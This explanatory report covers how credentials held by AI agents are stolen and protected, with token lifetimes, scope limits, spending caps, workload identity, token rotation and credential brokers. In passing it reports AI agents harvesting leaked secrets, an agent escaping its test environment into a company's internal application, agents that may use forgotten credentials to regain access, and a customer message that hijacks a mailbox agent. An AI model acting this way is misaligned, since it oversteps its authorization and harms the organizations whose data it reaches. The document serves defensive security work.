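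Researchers have also found weaknesses in how platforms handle packages for agents. Smith (2026), in *A Package Name Was All It Took*, reports that the Phantom Labs team at the security company BeyondTrust used a package name to reach an AI agent's Amazon cloud credentials in its research. Operators can't always block this route by forbidding installation, because an agent that writes and runs code may need to install packages to do its normal work.

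Sender-constrained tokens don't rule out this attack, since a malicious program on the agent's machine may be able to use the private key even if it can't copy it.

### Companies that hold tokens for many customers

The company could also buy its mailbox agent as a service. The vendor would then hold the manager's refresh token and those of all its other customers. It would also hold the client secret, so a thief who broke in could use all of those tokens.

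The best-known case is the theft from Drift in August 2025. Drift is an AI chat agent from the software company Salesloft that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many had connected it by OAuth to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Google's threat intelligence group reported that month, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that an intruder had used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The tokens were genuine, so the intruder did not need a flaw in Salesforce.

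Google concluded that the intruder mainly wanted more credentials. The intruder searched the exported records for Amazon cloud keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Customer records can contain these secrets because people paste them into support requests. The intruder also used Drift tokens to read mail in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. This protected every affected customer at once, but they still had to find and replace any secrets in the stolen records.

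A break-in at one company can affect its customers' customers. In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts web applications, disclosed unauthorized access to its systems. AI Stats, a Vercel customer that runs a gateway for AI models, reported in its *Security Notice* (2026) that it had replaced its internal credentials as a precaution and found no evidence that anyone had accessed its users' data. It did not replace the API keys that its customers managed, but advised them to do so, which left them to decide whether to replace keys that may never have been at risk.

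Such incidents have become more frequent, at least among companies that serve AI developers. In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) say that their employer, the cloud security company Wiz, linked nine incidents at AI developer platforms in October 2026 to a trend of attacks by AI agents. Wiz sells protection against these attacks, and its count includes only incidents that companies chose to disclose.

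### What makes an agent's key valuable

A thief can turn a model key directly into computation, which costs money and is easy to resell. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, hrbrmstr (2026) set out decoy cloud keys, and thieves took 53 of them in six days. Within seconds of each theft, they tried the key on Amazon's cheapest language model, presumably to see whether it worked. Google has seen more buyers and sellers of AI accounts on criminal markets during 2026, and says the average advertised price per account more than doubled. SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in 'Operation Bizarre Bazaar'* describes a group that takes over exposed AI systems and resells access to them.

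The owner of the key usually gets the bill. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports on a small company in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month on AI. In February 2026, somebody stole its Google key and ran up $82,314 in charges in roughly two days. The company asked Google for relief but had not received any by early March. METR's thief used more in total but less per day, and METR had free credits. A stolen model key could threaten a small company's business even if the thief never sees any of its data.

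A spending limit caps this kind of loss, provided the thief can't remove it. Unit 42 warns that attackers who steal a privileged developer's account, not just a key, can create new keys, lift billing limits and switch off usage alerts. This is a good reason to give an agent a key that can call the model but can't change the account's settings.

Many of an agent's credentials also open systems that contain other credentials. The Drift thief wanted Salesforce records largely for the secrets in them. SiliconANGLE reports another of Google's cases, from April 2026, in which an attacker used an exposed GitHub token to start expensive AI computing machines that the victim paid for. This is possible when the code service has permission to deploy to the cloud. Many websites reset a forgotten password by emailing the user a link, so a thief who can read the support manager's mail with the mailbox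 agent's credential may be able to take over her other accounts.

The thief's activity may also be hard to tell from the agent's. A request with a stolen bearer credential carries the agent's name, and Google notes that the cost and the blame fall on the legitimate account holder. The service may still notice that the request comes from an unfamiliar address, but a thief can avoid this by working from inside the victim's own systems. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal who did this on a large scale. According to Biometric Update, the criminal got into one organization's cloud account and then ran a group of AI agents there. The agents' attacks on third parties came from the organization's legitimate addresses.

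Heavy or irregular use doesn't necessarily reveal a theft either. The Mexican company's two-day bill was about 455 times its normal monthly spending, which should be easy to detect automatically. But METR's own usage was so high and uneven that $600,000 worth of stolen computation did not stand out for three weeks. Operators who run many agents for long periods are more likely to be in METR's position, because their agents' normal use includes sudden bursts, failed requests and overnight work.

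## How much harm does a shorter lifetime prevent?

How much harm a shorter lifetime prevents depends on what a thief can do before the credential expires and whether the thief can get another one. In the METR case, the thief used one stolen key for three weeks. If the key had expired after an hour, the thief might have lost access the same day. But the thief also had a login on the researcher's machine, and could perhaps have copied the next key too.

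### The exposure window

A stolen credential stops working when it expires or when its owner gets it revoked, whichever comes first. The exposure window is therefore:

```
exposure window = the smaller of
    (a) remaining life
    (b) time to detect + time to decide + time to propagate
```

| Term | Starts with | Ends when | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life | The theft | The credential expires | A shorter lifetime |
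| Time to detect | The theft | A person or program notices it | Spending alerts, decoy credentials, scans for leaked secrets |
| Time to decide | The detection | A person or an automatic rule orders the revocation | A list of the programs that use the credential, and authority to cancel it at once |
| Time to propagate | The order | The last service refuses the credential | Services that check with the issuer at each request |

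METR's window was about 21 days, nearly all of it time to detect. Suppose its key had had a fixed lifetime, the theft had come at a random moment in that lifetime, and the thief could not have got a replacement. The average window would then have been:

| Lifetime of the key | Average exposure window |
|---|---|
| No expiry | 21 days |
| 90 days | 19 days |
| 30 days | 14 days |
| 7 days | 3.5 days |
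| 1 hour | 30 minutes |

Replacing keys every 90 days, the interval in the SANS Institute's survey question, would have shortened the thief's access by only about 12% on average. A 90-day key has an average of 45 days left when it is stolen, and METR found the thief well before 45 days had passed. A key's lifetime makes a large difference only when it is shorter than the owner's response time, or not much longer. An owner who always revokes stolen keys within ten minutes would gain almost nothing by cutting the keys' lifetime from 90 days to 7.

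### Whether a thief has enough time

A short window prevents harm only if the thief needs longer than that. If a theft comes at a random moment in a token's life, the chance that enough time remains is:

```
chance = 1 - (time the thief needs / lifetime of the token)
```

The chance is zero if the thief needs the token for its whole lifetime or longer. If the thief needs five minutes, a one-hour token leaves enough time when it is stolen in its first 55 minutes, which is about 92% of thefts, while a five-minute token never does. But a thief who needs only ten seconds still succeeds against the five-minute token about 97% of the time.

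| Token lifetime | Thief needs 10 seconds | 5 minutes | 8 minutes | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 minutes | 99% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 99.7% | 92% | 87% | 0% |
| 24 hours | 99.99% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 88% |

To stop half of all thefts, a token can last only twice as long as the thief needs. If the thief needs ten seconds, the token can last only 20 seconds. A 30-day task would then need 129,600 tokens instead of 720 one-hour tokens, and any outage at the issuer would stop the agent almost immediately.

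These figures assume that the thief steals one token at a random moment and can't renew it, and that nobody revokes it before it expires. Real thefts often break these assumptions, usually in ways that help the thief.

A thief may get several tries. If a thief needs four minutes and tokens last five, a token stolen at a random moment has a 20% chance of lasting long enough. Ten separate thefts have an 89% chance of yielding at least one such token. The agents that stole keys from gateways worked through hundreds of targets, so a low success rate would not necessarily have discouraged their operators.

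Thefts may also not happen at random points in a token's lifetime. If the thief's own request makes a system issue a token, the thief gets the token's full lifetime. Tokens in old logs, by contrast, are likely to have expired. A log of one day's one-hour tokens has at most one or two that still work when the day ends, and none a week later.

Whether the thief can get renewed tokens matters most. A thief who stays inside the agent, or on its machine, receives every new token the agent does. Over the 30-day task, such a thief can use all 720 hourly tokens, and shortening each token's lifetime to five minutes would only raise the number to 8,640. The thief keeps access until the operator removes them and the last token they copied expires. The same applies to a thief elsewhere who holds the mailbox agent's refresh token and client secret. Short-lived access tokens still help somewhat in these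 cases, because copies stop working soon after the operator cuts off the thief's source of new tokens.

### How quickly thieves use what they steal

The ten-second figure comes from hrbrmstr's decoy cloud keys, which the decoy machines created only when a thief asked for them. On 29 August a thief in Tokyo tried such keys on a language model ten seconds after a decoy issued them, and on 3 September a machine in Brussels did the same. A second group, working from other machines, made 34 calls in one second to check the limits on sending email and text messages.

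Ten seconds is the time to a first attempt, and a thief may need longer to steal anything valuable. With a model key, though, even the first successful call is worth something to the thief. These thieves also received newly issued credentials, so a five-minute lifetime would have stopped none of them.

A case Microsoft disclosed in November 2026 took longer but went much further. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, an article sponsored by GitGuardian, an AI agent searched public code on GitHub, found an application's client secret, and used it to sign in to Microsoft's cloud. Five minutes after starting the search, it was taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing secrets. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, but the agent corrected them in about 28 seconds.

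The five minutes include the search, so the agent needed less time than that once it had the secret. Infobae stresses that this was one observed case, not an average.

Press accounts differ on whether the agent in the five-minute case was running Artex, the framework behind the gateway thefts. The GitGuardian-sponsored article calls it an Artex agent. Cybersecurity360, an Italian security magazine, says that Microsoft attributed the case to agentic software in general, and Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) mentions only "an AI agent". The summary of Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) names Artex as the tool that attackers used to search GitHub, but mentions only "agents" when describing what followed. Attackers used Artex in the wider campaign, but whether they used it in this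 case is uncertain, which doesn't affect the five-minute figure.

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) is Sysdig's own account of the intruder who found Amazon cloud keys in a public storage folder. On 28 November 2025, the intruder went from stolen keys to full administrative control in eight minutes, including two failed attempts to reach the right account. Brucato and Clark infer from the speed and style of the code that a language model wrote it.

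Other intrusions took longer. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* relays a case from Google in which attackers went from a compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes. A group that Microsoft links to China needed just under three hours from when it first chose targets. These times are measured from different starting points, and security companies have reason to publish the most alarming cases, so the figures show what is possible rather than what is typical. But a one-hour token would probably have lasted long enough for the attackers in all but the slowest of these cases.

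### How slowly owners respond

Owners often take years to cancel a leaked secret, if they do it at all. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets that it had found in public code in earlier years and had confirmed as valid at the time. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives the share that still worked:

| Year GitGuardian found the secret | Still valid in January 2026 |
|---|---|
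| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

If owners behaved alike from year to year, they cancelled about 23% of the secrets within roughly a year and only another 13% over the next three, so an owner who doesn't act early will probably never act. GitGuardian attributes this to the same fear of outages that SANS found. The retest covers only secrets that GitGuardian can check automatically, so the figures for other kinds, such as ordinary passwords, may differ.

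Deleting a credential from the code doesn't help much, because the project's history keeps the old version. GitGuardian gave an Artex agent a simulated project containing nine credentials. Whenever the agent investigated, it found eight of them, including an Amazon key that the developer had deleted in the next change. It started looking within 13 seconds, even when its instructions did not mention credentials. The agent refused to use what it found, so the test measures only its ability to find credentials. The result suggests that a thief can now find a four-year-old credential almost as easily as a new one.

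A shorter lifetime helps most here. If every one of those secrets had expired after a year, none from 2022, 2023 or 2024 would have worked in the retest, even if nobody had noticed the leak. The same limit would not have stopped a thief who found a secret on the day it was published. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that, from 28 October 2026, Microsoft saw a single internet address sign in to several organizations' accounts with leaked application credentials that still worked. Jones doesn't give the age of those credentials, so we can't tell how many of the sign-ins a given lifetime could have prevented.

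Even an owner who is watching may respond too slowly to prevent harm from a stolen credential that lasts more than a few hours. Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes a case at the security company Barracuda in which an attack began with an unused cloud key and reached about ten cloud accounts over 44 hours before anyone detected it. The magazine gives no source for the figure, so it deserves little weight.

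### Lifetime or scope?

Much of the published advice, including Google's, recommends both a short lifetime and a narrow scope, meaning few permissions on few resources. The disagreement is about which to fix first, since an operator with a hundred agents can't do everything at once.

The argument for shortening a credential's lifetime is that expiry works even if the owner has forgotten the credential, never learns of the theft, and doesn't know what the credential can reach. In GitGuardian's data, long-lived secrets account for 60% of all violations of its customers' rules on handling secrets. Narrowing a credential's scope, by contrast, requires knowledge that owners may not have, because someone has to work out what the agent needs and update its permissions when its job changes.

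Against a fast thief, limiting what a credential permits matters more than shortening its lifetime. A thief who acts in ten seconds will beat any lifetime an agent could practically use, but can do only what the credential allows. In hrbrmstr's experiment, the decoy credentials carried a rule that denied every action, and Amazon's cloud refused all the thieves' calls to language models. The only call that succeeded was one that reports whose credential it is, which probably convinced the thieves that the credential was genuine. The decoys show that acting quickly doesn't help a thief whose stolen credential has no permissions, though a real agent would need some permissions to work.

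Sysdig's case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a scope is narrow. The victim had restricted what the stolen keys could do with AI models. But the keys also had a permission that sounds like routine maintenance, which let them change the code of small programs that ran in the victim's cloud account. This made all the other restrictions pointless, because one of those programs ran with administrative rights. The intruder replaced its code with instructions to create a new key for an administrator, then read the key from the program's output. By the end, the intruder had used 19 identities in the account.

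A shorter lifetime would not have helped much. If the stolen keys had lasted an hour and the theft had happened at a random moment in that hour, the intruder would still have had an 87% chance of getting the eight minutes needed. After that, it would not have mattered when the original keys expired, because the intruder had a new administrator key that didn't depend on them. Removing the permission to change that one program would have blocked the intruder's route, although the intruder might have found another.

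Whether an operator should first shorten a credential's lifetime or narrow its scope depends on how the credential is likely to leak. A key that developers paste into configuration files may sit in public code for years before a thief finds it, so an expiry date would protect it well. A token that an agent handles while receiving messages from strangers is more likely to reach a thief who uses it at once, so scope matters more. If a credential can create other credentials or change programs that have greater rights, a thief may keep access after it expires, so the operator should deal with those permissions first in either case.

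### Limits that hold when time doesn't

Some limits on a stolen credential apply however long it works. The simplest is a spending cap, which METR had no way to set on its key. The Mexican company that lost $82,314 in about two days was losing roughly $1,715 an hour. If the thief had spent at that steady rate, the company's greatest possible loss under different limits would have been:

| Limit on the key | Greatest loss |
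|---|---|
| None, with the theft ending after two days | $82,314 |
| Expires after 24 hours | $41,157 |
| Expires after 1 hour | $1,715 |
| Expires after 5 minutes | $143 |
| Spending cap of $300 a month | $300 |

A $300 spending cap would have been well above the company's normal $180 a month. The thief would have reached it in about ten minutes, so it would have worked about as well as a ten-minute lifetime. Unlike a short lifetime, a cap limits the loss even if the thief spends faster. It also limits the loss if the thief gets new keys, as long as the provider applies it to the whole account. The thief can still exceed the cap if the provider is slow to count charges.

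A spending cap also limits costs that continue after a key expires. Sysdig's intruder started a machine that cost $32.77 an hour, or about $23,600 a month, and shut it down after five minutes for unknown reasons. If the intruder had left it running, the charges would have continued even after the key that started it expired. A $300 cap that shuts machines down would have stopped them after about nine hours.

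The drawback is that a thief who uses up the cap also stops the agent. The mailbox agent could then read no mail until somebody raised the cap. A cap is also hard to set for an organization like METR, whose normal use is high and irregular. A cap high enough never to interrupt its work would also let a thief spend a lot.

Spending caps don't protect data, which may cost almost nothing to copy. Suppose the support manager's mailbox holds 50,000 messages and receives about 200 more each day. A thief who can download 100 messages a second could take the whole mailbox in a little over eight minutes, which a one-hour token would usually allow. If the token covered only the current day's mail, the thief could get at most about 200 messages in a day, even with ten hours of access. Gmail's permission to read mail covers the whole mailbox, so the company would need a separate component between the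 agent and Gmail to enforce the one-day limit.

The company could also limit how many times a credential works. OAuth already does this with the code that the mailbox agent exchanges for its first tokens, which Hardt's standard limits to one use. Suppose the agent normally makes 200 calls a day, and the company gives it a credential that works 250 times. At 34 calls a second, the rate that hrbrmstr's decoys recorded, a thief would use it up in about seven seconds. With a one-hour token that had no such limit, the thief could make 122,400 calls at the same rate.

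A stolen single-use credential is useless to the thief once the agent has used it. If the thief uses it first, the agent's own request fails, which at least gives the operator a reason to investigate. However, the agent needs a new credential for every request, and if it crashes after sending a request, it may not know whether it has already used its credential.

Neither kind of limit works if the thief can keep obtaining new credentials. An agent that receives a fresh 250-use credential every hour could make 180,000 calls over a 30-day task, and so could a thief who has compromised the agent. The issuer therefore has to count uses against the agent's whole grant of authority rather than against each credential. A limit on uses also prevents little harm if a single use can do great damage, as when the intruder in Sysdig's report created an administrator's key with one call.

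According to Help Net Security's article on Artex's spread, a researcher's Artex agent escaped from its test environment and got into an internal sales application at WorkOS, which provides identity software to developers. The application accepted a predictable credential that WorkOS had meant only for local development. A shorter lifetime would have helped little if the agent could also guess the next credential. Nothing limited how much customer data a caller could extract, and WorkOS's monitoring did not flag the activity. The researcher came forward and deleted the data.

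## How can an agent run for months without a lasting secret?

An agent that works for months can use short-lived credentials throughout, but it has to prove at each renewal that it should get the next one. If that proof is a string in a file, a thief who copies the file can renew as well. Four designs prevent this or limit what the copy is worth. An operator can combine them, and the mailbox agent could use all four:

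| Design | Where it could help the mailbox agent | What a thief gets from a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Workload identity | Ticketing certificate | The agent's identity until the certificate expires |
| Refresh-token rotation | Access to the mailbox | Access until shortly after the agent's next renewal, in most cases |
| Sender-constrained tokens | Any service that enforces the check | Nothing, without the private key |
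| Credential broker | Model key | A placeholder that works only through the broker |

### Workload identity and token exchange

With workload identity, the agent doesn't need a stored secret because the platform can identify the program making the request. SPIRE is one of several implementations of the SPIFFE specification. A SPIRE server issues the identities, and a small program on each machine hands them out. SPIRE calls this program an "agent", but it is called the helper below to avoid confusion with AI agents.

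An administrator first registers the mailbox agent with the server. In simplified form, the entry links an identity to the properties that a program must have to receive it:

```
identity:   spiffe://example.com/mailbox-agent
machine:    spiffe://example.com/support-server
required:   user account 1001
            program file /opt/mailbox/agent
```

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes what happens next, using a machine in Amazon's cloud as the example:

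1. The helper gets a document from Amazon that identifies the machine, and sends it to the server.
2. The server asks Amazon whether the document is valid, then issues the helper its own identity.
3. The helper fetches the entries for its machine. It requests a certificate for each registered program and keeps the certificates in a cache.
4. The mailbox agent asks the helper for its certificate over a local connection, without sending a password or key.
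5. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and what its properties are.
6. If the properties match the entry, the helper gives the agent its certificate and private key.

The agent can now prove its identity to the ticketing system. SPIFFE can also issue the identity as a signed token, but it recommends certificates where possible because a thief who intercepts a token can reuse it. Sometimes only a token will work, for example when a load balancer sits between the two programs.

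The ticketing system accepts this certificate because it trusts the company's issuer. Other services may accept only access tokens from their own authorization server. The agent can then use token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, standardize. It sends its identity token and asks for an access token in return:

```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example.com
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

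grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=[the agent's identity token]
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
&scope=reports.read
```

The authorization server verifies the identity token's signature, looks up what this program may do, and returns a short-lived access token. Somebody has to configure the server in advance to trust the company's issuer, and an outside provider may not allow this.

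If the agent is acting for the support manager, the new token can name her alone (impersonation) or both her and the agent (delegation). With impersonation, the service's records would suggest that she did everything herself. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends delegation for this reason. The standards for delegation are incomplete. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard, points out that existing specifications don't represent who is acting for whom consistently across different kinds of token.

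A thief who copies the certificate and its private key can pose as the agent until the certificate expires. The *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* from CNCF, an open-source foundation, recommends short-lived keys and certificates for this reason. Encryption Consulting, a security vendor, gives one hour as a common lifetime. But token exchange can extend the thief's access. A thief who exchanges a one-hour identity token just before it expires may get an access token that lasts another hour, for a total of nearly two hours.

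Workload identity can also fail without a theft. If the registration entry requires only a certain user account, every program under that account can get the agent's identity, including a malicious package that the agent installed. Requiring a particular program file as well means fewer programs qualify, but it doesn't help if the malicious code runs inside the agent's own process. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity authenticates "the container and not the content". An attacker who takes over the SPIRE server can do more damage by using its signing keys to create an identity for any program in the company's system.

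For machines that no platform can identify, the SPIRE server can create a join token, a shared secret that expires as soon as the helper uses it. Somebody still has to deliver the token, but a copy made after its first use is useless. Otsuka and colleagues report that version 1.21 of HashiCorp's Vault accepts workload identities directly, so an agent no longer needs a stored vault token to get its other secrets.

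### Refresh tokens that work once

Workload identity can't replace the manager's consent to let the agent read her mail. If the mail provider represents that consent with a refresh token, it can at least make each token work only once:

1. The agent sends refresh token R1 to the authorization server.
2. The server returns an access token and a new refresh token, R2. It retires R1 but keeps a record that both belong to the same grant.
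3. The agent saves R2 and uses it for the next renewal, which produces R3.
4. If anyone sends a retired token, the server revokes the refresh token that is currently active.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) explains the reasoning in its OAuth security guidance. If a thief and the agent both use the same refresh token, one of them must eventually present a retired token. The server can't tell which of them it was, so it cuts off both. The agent then needs the manager's consent again.

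Suppose the agent renews every hour and a thief copies R1 just after the agent receives it:

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The thief copies R1 | The server sees nothing |
| 9:01 | The thief sends R1 | The thief gets R2 and an access token |
| 9:59 | The thief sends R2 | The thief gets R3 and an access token that lasts until 10:59 |
| 10:00 | The agent sends R1 | The server detects the reuse and revokes R3 |
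| 10:59 | The last access token expires | The thief loses access |

The thief has nearly two hours of access, compared with months if the same refresh token kept working. If the thief first tries R1 after the agent's 10:00 renewal, the attempt fails but still triggers a revocation, so the agent loses access.

Rotation doesn't detect a theft until the agent and the thief have both used the same refresh token. If the company has abandoned the agent, the agent will never send its old token, and the thief can keep renewing. The IETF recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period without use, but the thief's renewals prevent that. Rotation also doesn't detect a thief who copies only access tokens.

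A lost network reply can cause a false alarm. The agent sends R1, and the server retires it and sends back R2, but the connection drops before R2 arrives. The agent detects only a failed request, so it sends R1 again. The server detects a retired token and revokes R2. If this happens at three in the morning, the mailbox agent stops until the manager is available to consent again.

This could happen fairly often with short-lived access tokens. If one reply in 10,000 is lost and the agent always retries, an agent that renews hourly has about a 7% chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day task, compared with about 58% for an agent that renews every five minutes.

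The server could reduce false alarms by accepting the previous refresh token for another 30 seconds and returning the same replacement. If a thief used a copy of the previous token during those 30 seconds, the server wouldn't notice until the thief and the agent both tried to renew again. The extra 30 seconds don't help an agent that crashes before saving R2 and restarts ten minutes later. Two copies of an agent that share one refresh token will also set off the alarm unless a single component handles renewals for both.

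The IETF's requirement to rotate or sender-constrain refresh tokens applies only to public clients, which have no credentials of their own. It doesn't apply to the mailbox agent, which has a client secret.

### Tying tokens to a private key

With DPoP, the agent can create the key pair for signing its proofs itself, so nobody has to deliver a secret to it.

When the agent asks for an access token, it sends a proof that includes its public key in a field called `jwk`. The authorization server puts a hash of that key into the access token. In the format that Fett and colleagues specify, a simplified token for the mailbox agent would look like this:

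```
{
  "sub": "support-manager@mail.example",
  "exp": [time at which the token expires],
  "cnf": { "jkt": "[hash of the agent's public key]" }
}
```

For each request, the service hashes the public key in the proof and checks that the result matches `jkt`. The `ath` field ties the proof to that one access token.

Mutual TLS does the same job at the level of the encrypted connection. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *RFC 8705*, describe the process:

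1. The agent connects to the authorization server, presents its certificate, and proves that it has the private key.
2. The server issues an access token containing a hash of the certificate, in a field called `x5t#S256`.
3. The agent connects to the service with the same certificate and sends the access token.
4. The service hashes the certificate from the connection and rejects the request if the result doesn't match the token.

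Mutual TLS doesn't need a separate signature for each request, but it can be harder to set up because the service has to request a certificate as the connection opens, before it can see whether the token requires one. Campbell and colleagues expect many services to require certificates everywhere or put the protected part at a separate address. DPoP works through ordinary web requests, but its proof covers only a request's method and address, so the ordinary encrypted connection has to protect the message body from changes.

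Replacing the agent's certificate can interrupt its access. Campbell and colleagues require the agent to use the same certificate to get a token and to use it. If SPIFFE replaces the certificate every half hour, the agent also needs a new access token each time, even if the old one hasn't expired. Replacement is a bigger problem for a public client, because the server should also tie its refresh token to the certificate, and a client that lost the old certificate would need the user's consent again.

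DPoP alone wouldn't protect the mailbox agent's refresh token. According to Fett and colleagues, the server doesn't tie a refresh token to the DPoP key if the client has its own credentials. A thief with both the refresh token and the client secret could create a new key pair and get access tokens that work with it. The company could prevent this by replacing the client secret with a certificate, if the authorization server supports that, and keeping the certificate's private key in hardware that won't release it.

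Hardware stops a thief from copying the key, but malware on the same machine can still use it. Fett and colleagues note that an attacker who runs code inside the client can make the client sign new proofs while it is online, then use those proofs from another computer. If the client is a web page, the attacker loses this access when the user closes it, but an agent that runs for months is nearly always online, which gives the attacker longer to obtain new proofs.

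The attacker can also prepare proofs with future dates and use them after losing access to the machine. Because each proof contains a hash of an existing access token, these proofs work only until that token expires. The service can require each proof to include a recent nonce, a value the service chose. An attacker can't predict later nonces, so proofs prepared in advance soon stop working. But none of this helps if the attacker can get the authorization server to issue tokens for the attacker's own key. Fett and colleagues describe how malicious code in a browser application could do this, after which the attacker no longer needs the victim's machine.

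### A broker that keeps the real key

A credential broker keeps the real key in a separate program and adds it to the agent's requests. For the mailbox agent's model key, the sequence would be:

1. The agent sends its request to the broker, with a placeholder where the key would normally go.
2. The broker identifies the agent, preferably through workload identity.
3. The broker checks whether its rules allow the request.
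4. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request to the model provider.
5. The broker returns the provider's reply to the agent.

The broker can't simply insert the key when a service, such as Amazon's cloud, expects callers to sign their requests with it. *AWS Security Digest #260*, an issue of a security newsletter, describes a proxy that gives the agent fake Amazon keys. The agent's software signs requests with them as usual. The proxy checks the signature, signs the request again with the real key, and records which permissions the request used.

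The newsletter also describes a broker that keeps short-lived Amazon credentials in memory instead of in files or environment variables, which protects them from a thief who copies the disk. But if the broker gives a credential to the agent, the agent can still disclose it, and even a brief disclosure can do harm. In experiments the newsletter summarizes, AI agents used a leaked Amazon key to find and download data in about a minute. Along the way, they found credentials for another account and used them to gain greater access.

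Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) propose a similar separate program, called a credential wallet, in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*. The agent can ask the wallet to prove its authority to a service, but can't retrieve the credential. The wallet accepts only messages of a fixed form. It also gives the same reply to every request it refuses, so that an attacker can't learn its rules by trying different requests. Subramanian and Sengupta say this reduces the risk without eliminating it. Their paper is a design proposal and doesn't show how well wallets work in practice.

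If a broker holds the model key, a thief who copies all of the agent's files doesn't get it. But the broker stores that key along with other agents' keys, which makes it an attractive target, as the exposed AI gateways were. A broker is much safer if only the company's own agents can reach it than if anyone on the internet can.

A hijacked agent can also send harmful requests through the broker without ever seeing a key. For example, a customer's message could cause the mailbox agent to search for mail about salaries. The request comes from the right program, so the broker adds the mailbox credential and forwards the request. Surapani and colleagues relate such cases to the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its authority for someone who lacks it. The broker can prevent some of this by checking the request as well as the caller. It could let the agent read today's mail and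 open tickets but block searches of old mail.

The broker must also send each key only to addresses on a fixed list. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could make the broker send a request containing the real key to the attacker's server. The broker should also remove the key from replies, because a service might repeat the original request in an error message.

MCP servers already act as brokers when they call other services for an agent. South notes that MCP has not fully standardized how these servers authenticate to services such as Salesforce and GitHub, so the servers often use custom code. An operator can't assume that an MCP server keeps keys safe just because the agent connects to it through OAuth.

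### When renewal fails

An agent should renew each credential well before it expires, so that it has time to try again if something goes wrong. Encryption Consulting says that programs using SPIFFE usually renew at about half the credential's lifetime. This leaves a one-hour credential with 30 minutes for retries, but shorter lifetimes leave much less:

| Lifetime | Renewals in 30 days | Time left for retries |
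|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 17,280 | 2.5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1,440 | 30 minutes |
| 24 hours | 60 | 12 hours |

If the issuer fails, every agent that depends on it may eventually stop. With one-hour credentials renewed at half-life, the first agents could stop after 30 minutes, and all of them would stop within an hour. SPIRE's helper can hand out cached certificates while the server is down, but only until they expire. An operator can run several issuing servers, and can have agents wait a random time between retries so that they don't all contact the issuer when it recovers. A static emergency key would also keep the agents running, but a thief could steal it at any time, not just during an outage.

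Outages from expired certificates are apparently common. Encryption Consulting cites a July 2025 survey by DigiCert, a certificate company, in which 45% of enterprises reported certificate-related downtime in the previous year. Encryption Consulting blames this largely on static, long-lived credentials for programs. The figure doesn't show whether automatic renewal would have prevented the outages, and both companies sell certificate services.

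Differences between computers' clocks can also cause failures. A service may reject a new DPoP proof as too old if the agent's clock is five minutes slow, or as dated in the future if it is five minutes fast. Fett and colleagues let servers accept proofs dated a few seconds or minutes ahead. In one of their examples, the access token becomes valid five seconds before the time on the request that produced it, so a service with a slightly slow clock would still accept the token. A server can also put its own time in the nonce, in which case the agent's clock doesn't matter.

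An agent that retries a DPoP request needs to sign a new proof, even if the first attempt failed only because of the network. Otherwise, the service may recognize the proof's identifier and reject the retry as a replay. Fett and colleagues warn that clients with frequent network errors may also have trouble with servers that enforce nonces strictly.

Some renewals fail because the user's permission has ended. Suppose the manager consented for 10 days but the agent's task takes 30. The agent can renew its access tokens until day 10, and then it should stop. If the server reports how long the permission will last, as Watson's draft proposes, the agent can ask the manager for an extension before it starts the task, or a few days before the permission ends. It should also save its progress so it doesn't repeat completed work if she grants the extension later.

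The mail provider may also end the agent's access for other reasons. The IETF allows servers to revoke refresh tokens after a password change or logout, and recommends that the tokens expire after a period of inactivity. An agent that prepares one report a year could find its refresh token expired every time it starts, even though nobody meant to withdraw its access.

If an outage keeps the issuer from responding, the agent can wait and try again. If the issuer responds that the permission has ended, the agent should report this to a person. NIST warns that agents may exploit vulnerabilities or use forgotten credentials to reach their goals, so an agent that loses access during a task might look for another way in. The operator should therefore use ordinary code that the model can't control to stop the task.

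Asking for consent more often would make an agent less likely to keep access after its job ends. But NIST and South warn that people who receive too many requests begin to approve them without thinking. A manager whose forty agents each ask for consent every day is unlikely to read every request.

### Services that accept only static keys

If the mailbox agent's model provider accepts only an API key, the company can switch to a provider that supports a safer way to authenticate, or keep using the key and limit the risk.

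NIST makes a strong case for replacing such keys, arguing that they have caused many serious security incidents and that standards for short-lived, narrowly limited credentials already exist. A vault doesn't change what a thief can do with a leaked key. If companies keep making exceptions, service owners also have less reason to offer alternatives. These exceptions could cover a large share of agents, since Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 45.6% for organizations that run agents on shared API keys.

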